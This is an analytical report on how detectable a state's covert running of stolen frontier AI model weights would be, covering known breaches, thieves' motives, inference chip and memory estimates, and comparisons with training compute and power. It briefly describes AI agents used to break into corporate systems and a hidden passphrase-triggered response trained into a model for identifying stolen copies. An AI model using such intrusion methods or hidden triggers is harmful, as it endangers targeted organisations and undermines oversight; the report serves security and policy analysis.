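# How detectable the covert running of a stolen frontier AI model would be

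## What a thief gets, and what there is to detect

The weights of an AI model are the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. A large language model of the kind that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell consists of files that hold a very large number of weights, plus a much smaller amount of software that does arithmetic with them. Anyone who copies the files and has software to run them can use the model. This makes the files of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at a given time, an obvious target for a foreign state. It also raises the question of whether anyone would notice if a state stole such a model and ran it in secret.

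The answer depends on the difference between making a model and running one. Models process text as tokens, which average roughly three quarters of an English word. In training, the developer starts with nearly random weights and has the model predict the next token in a long stretch of text. Software then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The developer repeats this over trillions of tokens, on thousands of chips that work together for weeks or months. Further rounds, in which the model practises tasks such as writing code, produce the final set of weights.

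Inference means running the finished model. Software turns the user's text into tokens, and the chips pass those tokens through the weights to calculate a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The weights stay the same throughout. An agent, which is a running instance of the model that works on a task over many steps, may repeat this loop for hours. *Fireworks AI* (Bordeaux, 2026), a profile of a company that runs models for other firms, describes training as periodic and inference as a recurring cost that generally grows with use.

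A thief therefore avoids the training run, with its large cluster of chips, data and failed experiments, but still needs chips for inference. These chips together need enough fast memory to hold the weights, and producing twice as many tokens a day takes roughly twice as many chips. Depending on his purpose, the thief might need anywhere from about a hundred to about a hundred thousand chips.

A thief who runs the model on his own chips gets privacy. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a lawful example. The company, which hosts AI models and datasets, used GLM 5.2 to analyse a break-in at its own systems. GLM 5.2 is an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download). Because the model ran on the company's own machines, none of the attacker's data left them. A state running a stolen model would have the same protection, because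 the developer would not see the questions or the answers.

Some thieves steal only access to a model, not its weights. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that researchers at Google and its subsidiary Mandiant found criminals running models through hijacked corporate accounts. One of them made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim owing nearly a million dollars. The victim can spot the theft from the bill and cancel the key. Someone running stolen weights generates no bill for the developer and needs no key that could be canceled, but he has to find his own hardware. Weight theft also differs from distillation, which Toner (2026) defined in Senate testimony as prompting a model for outputs that can serve as training data for a different one. A distiller still has to train that second model.

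### The public record of weight theft

Very few thefts of model weights are publicly known, according to *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report by Alper. The report covers letters that Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, sent to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI on 30 September 2026. He asked the companies to describe their defences and to provide data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to get at their weights. He argued that a successful theft by China could erase the American lead in AI with a single click. Neither the companies nor the Chinese embassy in Washington immediately answered Reuters' requests for comment.

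Senators had made a similar inquiry five months earlier, in letters to nine companies published by Senator Banks's office (2026). They asked, among other things, whether the companies could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models and whether they had a policy of telling the government about threats. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) reports that they also asked how many Chinese nationals at each firm had direct or indirect privileged access to weights. Members of Congress had to ask, which suggests that there is no public register of such incidents, and perhaps no complete private one.

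The closest thing to a confirmed case happened at a hosting company, not a frontier laboratory. In October 2026 intruders twice broke into Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers. They first used the company's own internal credentials, and on 24 October they got in through a cloud provider that housed its development machines. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reported that investigators blamed the earlier breach on a well-known criminal group seeking money. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) reported that the company confirmed, in an updated notice of 9 November, that the intruders had also reached incomplete model weights belonging to some customers.

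In its initial notice, Fireworks said it had detected no unauthorised access to customers' models. The press accounts do not make clear which of the two breaches exposed the models. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, relaying Bloomberg, attributes the access to "partially created" models to the first breach. If that is right, Fireworks took about a month to learn that someone had reached model files on its own systems.

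Hosting companies had shown this weakness before. TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) describes how researchers at Wiz, a cloud security firm, broke into Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core and reached customers' private models. The researchers reported the flaws, and the providers fixed them. Most frontier weights are not stored on such platforms, so these cases are better evidence of the industry's habits than of the safety of the best models.

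Intruders have also got into frontier laboratories, though no one has disclosed a case in which they reached the weights. The Indian Express's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a Reuters investigation, lists several incidents. In 2023 an outsider broke into OpenAI's internal messaging and took details about its GPT-4 model. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential AI documents on behalf of China. In July the security firm Hacktron AI got into OpenAI's main code repository, which the company says does not contain weights. In October federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room.

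Later that month Cathedral, a start-up that sells AI-driven hacking to the US government, disclosed that its agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under twelve hours. They got in through flaws in third-party software. Anthropic told reporters that Cathedral had not reached source code or weights. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Anthropic also said that its own monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) concludes that each laboratory is in effect two companies, one that guards the model closely and one that sells licences and pays salaries with the same tools as any ordinary business. That may well be correct, but the evidence that the model is closely guarded consists largely of the laboratories' own statements.

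Press coverage up to late November 2026 contains no confirmed theft of a frontier laboratory's weights, but a theft becomes public only if someone notices it and chooses to disclose it. A state that stole a model to run it covertly would have every reason to keep the theft secret. Observers therefore cannot count on the developer to tell them that a model has been stolen.

### Site, use and model

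Detecting a covert deployment can mean three things. Site detection is learning that a computing site exists at some place. Use detection is learning that the site runs AI inference rather than training, scientific computing or something else. Model attribution is learning that the model running there is the stolen one. Each depends on a signature, which is any difference an outsider can observe between a site running AI chips and an ordinary site or, for attribution, between the stolen model and any other.

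Suppose analysts compare two satellite images of an industrial estate, taken a year apart, and find a new windowless hall with rows of cooling units on the roof and a new electrical substation beside it. They correctly conclude that the hall is a large data centre. This is only site detection, because they cannot tell from the images whether the hall holds a weather-forecasting centre, a training cluster or a chatbot service. Even if they had good reason to think the chips run inference, they would not know which model was running. Open-weight models are available to everyone, many states have domestic models, and a stolen model of similar size on the same chips would draw much the same power.

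The steps need not come in that order. A developer might recognise its own model behind an anonymous online service without knowing where the servers are. A defector from the project could reveal the location, use and model all at once. The value of each step also varies by country. Where there are already many known AI data centres, finding one more proves little, and a stolen model could run in one that analysts have known about for years. In a country with almost no AI industry, one unexplained data hall would be enough to start an inquiry.

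### Who would be looking

Intelligence agencies are one of two kinds of government body with both a reason to look for a stolen model and the means to do it. They collect satellite imagery, intercept communications and recruit human sources. They can investigate a site deep inside another state without that state's consent, and they can act on evidence that would never satisfy a court. Much of what they learn stays secret, so the public record is a poor guide to what they can do. They do sometimes publish findings. In September 2026, US intelligence agencies issued an advisory accusing Chinese AI companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness (Defense One, 2026). Those exchanges passed through the American firms' services or through intermediaries that resell access to them, so someone on the American side could keep records.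 Running stolen weights inside a foreign state produces no such records.

In the United States, the Commerce Department decides which chips need an export licence for which destination, and the Justice Department prosecutes people who evade the rules. They enforce export controls using licence applications, customs declarations, sales records, company registrations and whatever a court orders a suspect to hand over. They can arrest people and seize goods, at least where American law applies or a foreign government cooperates, but they have no authority to enter a data centre in China.

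Their cases concern diversion, the movement of export-controlled chips from a lawful buyer to a forbidden one. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced an indictment of three people over an alleged scheme to send US-assembled AI servers to China. Al Bayan's *السلطات الأميركية توقف رجلاً بتهمة تهريب خوادم متطورة إلى الصين* describes another case in more detail. Prosecutors accuse a Californian of buying servers worth more than 300 million dollars through his own technology company, shipping them to countries to which exports needed no licence, such as Malaysia and Singapore, and re-exporting them to China with forged documents. The shipments allegedly took place in 2023 and 2024, and US authorities arrested him in October 2026.

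With a delay of two years or more, the servers may have been running for most of their useful life by the time prosecutors lay charges. An export case also usually follows the hardware only until it disappears. It may show that a given number of chips reached China, and perhaps who received them, but prosecutors don't have to prove what the chips compute. Enforcers are therefore better able to establish that somebody holds unexplained hardware than any of the three things above. An intelligence agency could use that finding as a lead.

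### What the thief might want

The hardware a thief needs and the outside contact he risks depend on what he wants the model for. Study is the least demanding purpose, involving a small team and little regular traffic with the outside world. Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post he calls hastily written, that weights reveal a model's architecture but little about the research methods behind it. He makes an exception for models trained on their developer's internal documents, since a thief could extract trade secrets by asking for them. A thief could also retrain the model slightly to remove its safety guardrails, then use it for work the developer would have blocked, such as mass surveillance or weapons development.

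Cyber operations are a more active use, and a real case illustrates what a thief would gain. SFist's *Anthropic Says Its AI Chatbot Was Used By Chinese Hackers* (2025) reports that state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's model Claude against around 30 organisations. They worked through Anthropic's service. The company became suspicious, spent ten days mapping the operation, banned the accounts and warned the victims. With stolen weights, the same hackers would have had no account for Anthropic to ban. Defenders could still study the attacks on the victims' systems. The speed of an AI-run intrusion (Anthropic described thousands of requests, often several a second) might suggest that a model was involved, but would not by itself show which one.

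Automated research needs the most chips, because its benefit grows with the number of agents at work, and the experiments they design also need computing power. Banerjee sees the most value in stealing a model that its developer has not yet released. He imagines one that speeds up AI research fivefold, which would let a lagging country speed up its own laboratories by as much. Unreleased models of this general kind seem to exist. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, relaying Axios, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both have internal systems more powerful than the ones they offer. Automated research requires no outside contact, so even a very large project need not expose any of the model's output to foreigners.

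The thief could also sell access to the public, but Banerjee thinks this is unlikely. A state such as Russia lacks the chips and the economies of scale to match OpenAI's prices, so the service would lose money. An unreleased model might do better for a while, but he expects the developer would then release the model itself and undercut the thief. Open-weight models only a few months behind the frontier would further lower the stolen model's value. A public service would also let the developer test whether the model was its own. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train in a hidden response to a secret passphrase, then enter the passphrase into the suspect service and check the reply. Being caught would damage the state's diplomatic relations.

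The argument from price is the weaker part of this. Help Net Security describes an underground service called Jet Night that charges about 60 dollars a month for access that would legitimately cost 100 to 250. But Google's researchers believe the service can make a profit only by using stolen keys, which leave the victims to pay for the chips. Someone who stole a model's weights would have to pay for the chips themselves. A state, however, would not need to make a profit. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes China's distribution of open-weight models as a deliberate, state-backed strategy to build dependence abroad, and a government that subsidises open models for influence could also subsidise a stolen one.

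The risk that someone will recognize the model is harder to reduce. Anyone who can use a public service can question the model behind it, and the developer has the strongest reason to do so. A state that cares about secrecy would therefore be more likely to keep the model for its own agencies and laboratories. An observer would then have to look mainly for the chips.

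## How many chips it takes to run the model

The thief needs at least enough chips to hold the model in memory, which is a few dozen at most. The total can reach tens of thousands if the thief wants the model to read and write a lot of text, and most of the uncertainty in the total comes from not knowing how much.

### The memory floor

Chips do arithmetic far faster than they can fetch data from ordinary storage, so a model in use has to sit in the fast memory attached to the chips. The minimum number of chips, N, is:

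N = (P × b + C × w) ÷ M

Here P is the number of weights (parameters), b is the number of bytes per weight, C is the number of conversations open at once, w is the working memory per conversation, and M is the memory per chip. A weight takes one byte when stored in 8 bits and half a byte when stored in 4. The 4-bit format halves the memory the weights need, but it rounds them more coarsely, which may make the model slightly worse.

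OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their best models, so outsiders have to guess. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests, based on their speed, that OpenAI's "mini" models have several times fewer parameters than the full-sized ones. The sizes of open-weight models are more certain. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, give about 1.6 trillion parameters for V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and 2.8 trillion for Moonshot's Kimi K3. They also put Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Fable 5 in the same range as Kimi K3, but give no source.

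The table below shows the minimum number of Nvidia H200s or GB200 racks needed to hold models of 1 and 5 trillion weights, not counting the memory needed for conversations. The H200 has 141 gigabytes (GB) of memory, according to imec's *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?*, and usually comes in servers of eight. The GB200 rack has 72 newer chips with 186 GB each, according to Microsoft.

| Model | Size of weights | H200 chips needed | Eight-chip H200 servers | Share of one GB200 rack's memory |
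|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion, 4-bit | 500 GB | 4 | 1 | 4% |
| 1 trillion, 8-bit | 1,000 GB | 8 | 1 | 7% |
| 5 trillion, 4-bit | 2,500 GB | 18 | 3 | 19% |
| 5 trillion, 8-bit | 5,000 GB | 36 | 5 | 37% |

Conversations take up memory too. As a model works through a text, it stores intermediate results for every token in a "KV cache" so that it does not have to recalculate them at each step. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis found in *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* that loading V4 Pro onto a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips left room for about 22 million tokens of conversation. A server of B300 chips, which have 50% more memory, had room for 43 million.

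Those figures imply very roughly 30 kilobytes of memory per token, or 3 GB for a conversation of 100,000 tokens. A single H200 server running a 1-trillion-weight model at 8 bits would have room for about 40 such conversations. A GB200 rack running the 5-trillion-weight model at 8 bits could hold about 2,800, though that is probably too high because a larger model might need more memory per token.

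Kimi K3 is large enough for the floor to matter in practice. At 4 bits its weights take 1,400 GB, and Quilici and colleagues report that the model does not fit on a single eight-chip B200 server. Specialised hardware may lower the cost of reaching the floor. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) describes a $28,000 machine that can hold DeepSeek's R1, a model of 671 billion weights that otherwise needs a $350,000 server. The paper promotes the machine's chip, so the comparison deserves some caution.

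A thief who only wants to study the model could therefore run it on one to five ordinary servers. He would need more only to run many copies at once.

### Why writing is harder than reading

A model can process all the tokens of a prompt at once because they are available from the start, and this keeps a chip's arithmetic units busy. But it has to generate its output one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before. For every token it generates, the chips must fetch weights from memory again, and they do only about two operations per byte fetched.

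Engineers estimate the resulting speed with a simple rule, which *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) applies to inference:

speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can fetch from memory per second. An H200 can fetch about 4.8 trillion bytes and do about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. If it does only two operations on each byte it fetches, it does fewer than 10 trillion operations per second, about half a percent of its maximum.

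Batching recovers much of this loss. The chips fetch each weight once and use it for many conversations before fetching the next weight. With 200 conversations in a batch, an H200 would do about 400 operations per byte, which is close to the point where arithmetic becomes the limit. *InfiniLoRA* (2026) likewise puts the number of simultaneous requests needed to use the full bandwidth at tens to hundreds.

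Batching does not help with the KV cache, because each conversation has its own cache, which the chips must reread for each new token. In long conversations, the caches can take up as much memory as the weights or more. *Threshold-Based Exclusive Batching for LLM Inference* (2026) cites measurements in which generating text left more than half of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle, even with large batches.

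Larger batches also slow down each conversation. In one configuration described in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut total output per chip from about 5,900 to 200 tokens a second. A thief willing to wait can therefore get much more output from the same chips.

Most large models now also use a design called mixture of experts. Each layer contains many blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token (*Utility-Driven Speculative Decoding for Mixture-of-Experts*, 2025). An older "dense" model uses all its weights for every token. R1 has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion for any one token, which greatly reduces the data that a single conversation needs.

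The mixture-of-experts design makes large batches more important. R1 uses 8 of the 256 experts in a layer for each token, so each expert processes on average one thirty-second of the batch. An operator needs about 6,400 simultaneous conversations to give each expert 200 tokens. DeepSeek dealt with this in its own service by spreading each answer-generating copy of the model over 144 chips. Its published speeds imply that each copy handled more than 12,000 conversations at a time. A mixture-of-experts model therefore runs most cheaply on a cluster with many more chips than it needs to fit in memory.

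### The trouble with H100-equivalents

Analysts often measure computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to one H100, Nvidia's predecessor to the H200. The count here uses 8-bit operations per second, as the research group Epoch AI does. This measure suits training, where arithmetic is usually the main limit, but it can badly misstate inference capacity because it leaves out memory.

The H100 and H200 do arithmetic at the same speed, so each counts as one H100-equivalent. But SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* gives 982 tokens a second per chip, counting input and output, when each user receives 50 tokens a second, while its *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* gives 74 tokens a second per chip in the same test. The H100 has only 80 GB of memory, so a server with eight H100s has 640 GB. That is too little for R1's 671 GB of weights at 8 bits, so the operator has to split the model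 between servers.

Memory is unlikely to explain the whole gap. SemiAnalysis ran its H100 tests within one week in February 2026, but kept testing the H200 until May and tried more serving programs on it. A large, well-tuned cluster of H100s can do far better. In the SGLang Team's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), 96 H100s reached 22,300 output tokens a second per eight-chip server on prompts of about 2,000 tokens.

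Counting in H100-equivalents can also understate how useful a chip is for inference. This happens with chips that have slow arithmetic and fast memory, such as some that Nvidia designed to pass American export limits. Any figure for agents per H100-equivalent is therefore an average over very different chips.

### An estimate from DeepSeek's own service

DeepSeek published unusually detailed figures for its public service over the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025. The service used an average of 226.75 servers with eight H800 chips each, or 1,814 chips. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips but the same arithmetic speed, so each counts as one H100-equivalent. Over the 24 hours, the V3 and R1 models processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens.

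This is about 93 million output tokens per chip per day, or 1,070 a second. An agent writing 50 tokens a second without stopping would write 4.3 million a day, so each chip produced as much as about 21 such agents. The average covers the whole service, including the chips that read the prompts.

DeepSeek is the only source for these token counts, which The Decoder also reported at the time. DeepSeek gave an average speed of 73,700 input tokens a second for a server that reads and 14,800 output tokens a second for one that writes. At those speeds, the day's work would need about 96 servers for reading and 131 for writing, a total of 227, which matches the average number of servers that DeepSeek reported.

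The figure of 21 agents is based on 50 tokens a second for each agent, but DeepSeek's users received only 20 to 22, so each chip was serving about 50 slower conversations. Serving each user at 50 tokens a second would have required smaller batches and lowered the total output. The conversations were also short, with an average of about 5,000 tokens in the cache as each token was written.

A current frontier model probably also needs more computation per token than R1 did. If it needs five to ten times as much, or roughly 185 to 370 billion weights per token, a chip would generate 9 to 19 million tokens a day, which is the output of about 2 to 4 agents.

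The multiplier of five to ten is an assumption, and the open-weight models suggest it may be too high. V4 Pro has more than twice as many weights as R1 but uses only about a third more per token (49 billion). If closed models have changed in the same way, much of the multiplier is left over and could cover the longer conversations and faster replies that agents need.

### Testing the estimate against newer benchmarks

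SemiAnalysis' H200 test looks much worse than DeepSeek's figures at first sight. Each request in the test has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, so only about a ninth of the 982 tokens a second are output. That output is enough for about two agents per chip. This estimate is for R1 itself and is not adjusted for a heavier model.

Most of the difference comes from the workload, not the hardware. The test has eight tokens of new input for every token of output. DeepSeek had already processed 56% of its input and could fetch the results from disk, so its chips had to process only about 1.6 new input tokens per output token. DeepSeek's new input and output together come to about 2,770 tokens a second per chip, compared with 2,965 in SemiAnalysis' best result for R1 on the H200 with no minimum speed for each user.

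The newer and larger V4 Pro is a better stand-in for a stolen model. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200* reports 1,599 tokens a second per chip at 50 tokens a second per user, again with output making up a ninth of the total. At that rate, a B200 can support about 3.6 agents. A B200 counts as a little over two H100-equivalents, so each H100-equivalent supports about 1.5 agents. With different software, SemiAnalysis got a higher total at 75 tokens a second per user than at 50. At that higher rate, an H100-equivalent could do the work of about 2.5 agents.

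The size of the model makes a large difference. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* reports that, at 100 tokens a second per user, a B200 generated 117 output tokens a second with V4 Pro and 855 with Qwen3.5, which has a quarter as many weights. A closed model several times larger than V4 Pro might therefore support less than one agent per H100-equivalent at the same speed. The estimate of 2 to 4 agents is consistent with these tests if closed models resemble V4 Pro, but it is too high if they are much larger.

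Long contexts reduce the number further. A coding agent sends its whole history back to the model at every step. In the real coding sessions behind SemiAnalysis' *AgentX v1.0 methodology*, the median request had 142,000 tokens of input and only 444 of output. Nearly all of the input comes from earlier steps, so the chips can reuse results stored from those steps, but only if there is enough memory to hold them.

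Quilici and colleagues measured what happens when chip memory runs short. With 384 sessions at once, the B300 server already had 91% of the input in its chips' memory. The B200 server had only 73% with 196 sessions and had to fetch nearly 20% from slower memory. The B200 server can hold 22 million tokens, enough for 220 conversations of 100,000 tokens but only 22 of a million. Older chips run short of memory sooner. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T — H200 vs MI300X* reports just 370 tokens a second per H200, even when each user receives only 13 a second.

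Real agents, however, pause while programs run and web pages load, and other agents can use the chips in the meantime. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf*, a benchmark from a firm that compares AI models and hardware, replays coding sessions with these pauses included. The average input is about 27,000 tokens and the median output about 150. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* explains that the test times both the wait for the first token and the speed of writing after it. The result is the largest number of agents a system can run while meeting the speed targets.

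Vaughan (2026), in *AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck*, reports the first results for V4 Pro. At the slowest speed target, which Nvidia gives as 30 tokens a second, each chip in a GB300 rack, the successor to the GB200, ran 57.5 agents, while each H200 ran 1.4. A GB300 chip counts as about two and a half H100-equivalents, so the GB300 ran 23 agents per H100-equivalent, compared with 1.4 for the H200.

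That gap overstates the difference in hardware. Nvidia tuned and submitted the GB300 configuration, according to Artificial Analysis, which built the H200 one itself. Still, a thief with the newest racks could probably run many times more agents than one with the same number of H100-equivalents in older servers. For a mixed collection of chips, 2 to 4 agents writing continuously is a reasonable estimate, though it could be several times too high or too low.

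### What the four deployment sizes can do

The table below covers four sizes, from 100 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, which span the range from a small team to a national programme. The second and third columns apply the estimate from DeepSeek's service. The last column gives work in tasks of 100 million tokens. The UK AI Security Institute has allowed models up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent tries to break into.

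| H100-equivalents | Agents writing 50 tokens a second | Output tokens per day | Tasks of 100 million tokens per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200–400 | 0.9–1.9 billion | 140 |
| 1,000 | 2,000–4,000 | 9–19 billion | 1,400 |
| 10,000 | 20,000–40,000 | 90–190 billion | 14,000 |
| 100,000 | 200,000–400,000 | 0.9–1.9 trillion | 140,000 |

The task column assumes that the budget counts tokens read as well as written, and that the thief has recent chips. It uses a SemiAnalysis figure reported in Morph's *InferenceX, explained*. In the AgentX test, Kimi K3 handled 4,051 tokens a second per B300, with each user receiving 100 a second. At that rate, one attempt takes one B300 about seven hours, and 100 H100-equivalents are about 40 B300s.

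Almost all of those 4,051 tokens are input the model has already processed. If every request matched the median one in the AgentX sessions, only about 13 tokens a second would be output. Agents with such long histories would therefore write far less than the third column suggests, although they might still finish the number of tasks in the last column.

With 100 H100-equivalents, a thief could mount a serious hacking campaign. The state-sponsored hackers who misused Claude in 2025 targeted about 30 organisations, and this deployment could assign around ten agents to each. The deployment would be less efficient than the table implies, because a few hundred agents cannot fill the batches of thousands that a mixture-of-experts model needs to run efficiently. A thousand H100-equivalents would let an intelligence agency use the model every day for translation, analysis and hacking.

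A deployment of 10,000 H100-equivalents would be comparable to a frontier laboratory's internal use. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that roughly 30,000 agents were running at once on its main internal research platform. At 2 to 4 agents per H100-equivalent, that would take 7,500 to 15,000 H100-equivalents, or fewer if the agents spend much of their time waiting. A deployment of 10,000 would also generate about as many tokens a day as DeepSeek's entire public service did in February 2025. Automated research would need additional chips to run the experiments.

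With 100,000 H100-equivalents, the thief could run ten times as many agents or offer the model to the public on a large scale. Few covert purposes other than automated research require this many chips.

All of these numbers assume that the chips are busy day and night. Imec, a Belgian research institute, cites average use of only 15 to 22% for systems that serve companies' own developers, who work office hours. A team that used the stolen model as an office tool would get perhaps a fifth of the output in the table. A hacking or research programme could get much closer to that output, because autonomous agents can work through a queue of tasks overnight.

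### Software, architecture and engineers

Besides the weights, the thief needs serving software to load them, batch requests and manage the KV caches. Good serving software is free. The SGLang Team used open-source software for its results on 96 H100s, and it ran at speeds similar to those of DeepSeek's private system.

However, free software needs a description of how a model's layers fit together, and the developer of a closed model does not publish one. In the forum discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one participant points out that a weight file usually lists the name and size of each block of numbers, which reveals a good deal about the architecture. Another guesses that reconstructing the rest could take anything from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how unusual the design is. He and a third participant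 expect that someone able to steal the weights could probably steal the relevant code too. Theft of both seems more likely than theft of the weights alone, since a developer needs both to run the model.

Small mistakes in the reconstruction could be hard to notice. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, describe one that Nvidia's engineers made with V4 Pro, whose architecture is public. Part of Nvidia's serving software was written for models that represent each token internally with 4,096 numbers, but V4 Pro uses 7,168. The engineers removed the check that raised an error and left the wrong size in place. The model then ran without crashing but gave corrupted answers, and the fault went uncorrected for more than a week. A thief could look for such faults by comparing his copy's answers with those from the developer's public service, if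 the developer has released the model.

Weak engineering also raises the number of chips needed. When DeepSeek released V4 Pro, chips from Nvidia's competitor AMD could run it at only one or two tokens a second per user. AMD's engineers increased the throughput more than a hundredfold in 26 days. On Nvidia's B200, where the software worked well from the start, six weeks of improvements increased throughput by a factor of about 1.7. A thief with Nvidia chips and a conventional model might therefore need about twice as many chips as an expert operator. With poorly supported chips or an unusual architecture, the model might at first be unusable on any realistic number of chips.

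Without much tuning, a small team can expect results like imec's. Imec ran GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion weights, on a server with eight B200s and got about 175 tokens a second in total, or about 22 per chip. Eight simultaneous coding sessions already strained the server. SemiAnalysis' test of V4 Pro, a model twice the size, produced roughly 180 output tokens a second per chip. The workloads differ, since imec's agents were doing real coding tasks, but imec also suspected that its settings slowed the server and expected tuning to help.

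For a small covert team, a lack of engineers could matter more than a lack of chips. With imec's results, 100 H100-equivalents would support about 40 sessions, not several hundred agents. A state that can get 10,000 chips can probably also find people to tune the software, but more people would have to know about the operation.

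## How running the model compares with training it

A state that steals a frontier model avoids a training run that occupies more than 100,000 chips for about three months. The smallest of the four deployment sizes uses about 1/1,450 as many chips as such a training cluster, while the largest uses only about a third fewer. Chip counts also don't show that a deployment can be split into many separate parts, whereas training chips have to work together closely.

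### The chips in a training run

Analysts measure a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. The largest known run, according to Epoch AI, is that of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The number of chips needed for a run is:

chips = total operations ÷ (S × u × t)

Here S is the chip's top speed in operations per second, u is the share of that speed it achieves in practice, and t is the length of the run in seconds. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which is half its 8-bit speed. Developers have mostly trained with 16-bit numbers because coarser rounding can wipe out the tiny adjustments that each step makes to the weights. A chip in a large cluster might achieve 40% of its top speed, since it often has to wait for data from its memory or from other chips. A run of 100 days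 lasts 8.64 million seconds, so:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 145,000 H100s

The 40% and the 100 days are both assumptions. At 30% the run would need about 193,000 chips, and at 50% about 116,000. A developer can also use fewer chips by training for longer. At 40%, a 200-day run would need 72,000. Longer runs have accounted for about a third of the progress in scaling since 2018, according to Epoch AI.

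Epoch AI also estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, or about 102,000 H100s running for 100 days. The two estimates are consistent only if the chips averaged about 56% of their top 16-bit speed. That would be high, although xAI could have reached it by doing part of the work with 8-bit numbers. Epoch warns that its figures depend largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. The true number of H100s could easily be from 100,000 to 145,000, and the comparisons below use 145,000.

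OpenAI has since used a more powerful cluster. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas, in its largest run so far. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) identifies these as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, the generation found in GB200 racks. Each chip is equivalent to about two and a half H100s, so the cluster was equivalent to about 250,000 H100s.

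Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) says that training GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 GPUs took 90 to 120 days. At 40% utilization, that would be 8 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations, or roughly twice as many as for Grok 4. This estimate is weaker than the one for Grok 4 because Infobae does not explain where it got the duration, and some of the chips may have been used for only part of the run. Epoch's summary still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run in late September 2026, after Astra's release.

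The gap in computation between training and running a model will probably widen. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects OpenAI's next model to use 400,000 chips, equivalent to about a million H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) projected that the largest training run two years later would use the equivalent of 2.5 million. Training computation grows with both the number of weights and the number of tokens the model learns from, while the computation needed to generate a token grows mainly with the number of weights the model uses for it. If developers use part of the added computation for more training data and practice, a thief's computing needs will grow more slowly than theirs.

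A thief avoids the experiments that came before the final training run as well as the run itself. Epoch AI's figures for training compute leave out those experiments, which took most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Comparing a deployment with the final run alone therefore understates how much computing the theft saves.

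### From chips to power

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, not counting the other equipment it needs. For Grok 4, Epoch AI multiplies this by 2.03 to include other computing hardware, such as network switches, which gives about 1.4 kilowatts (kW) per chip. Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kW, or about 1.3 kW per chip, excluding switches outside the server. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how governments could enforce limits on AI development, rounds the per-chip figure to 1 kW.

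At a full load of 1.3 kW each, 145,000 H100s have an IT power of about 190 megawatts (MW), and a deployment of 10,000 would need 13 MW. Epoch assumes that chips in training draw about three quarters of their peak power on average.

Newer chips usually need less power for the same amount of computing, as shown by Epoch AI's estimates for large sites in *Meta Eagle Mountain* and in its overview of the largest AI data centres.

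| Site | Main type of chip | IT power | H100-equivalents | kW per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | Amazon Trainium | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1.27 |
| Eagle Mountain (Meta) | Nvidia | 133 MW | 151,000 | 0.88 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | Nvidia | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 0.85 |
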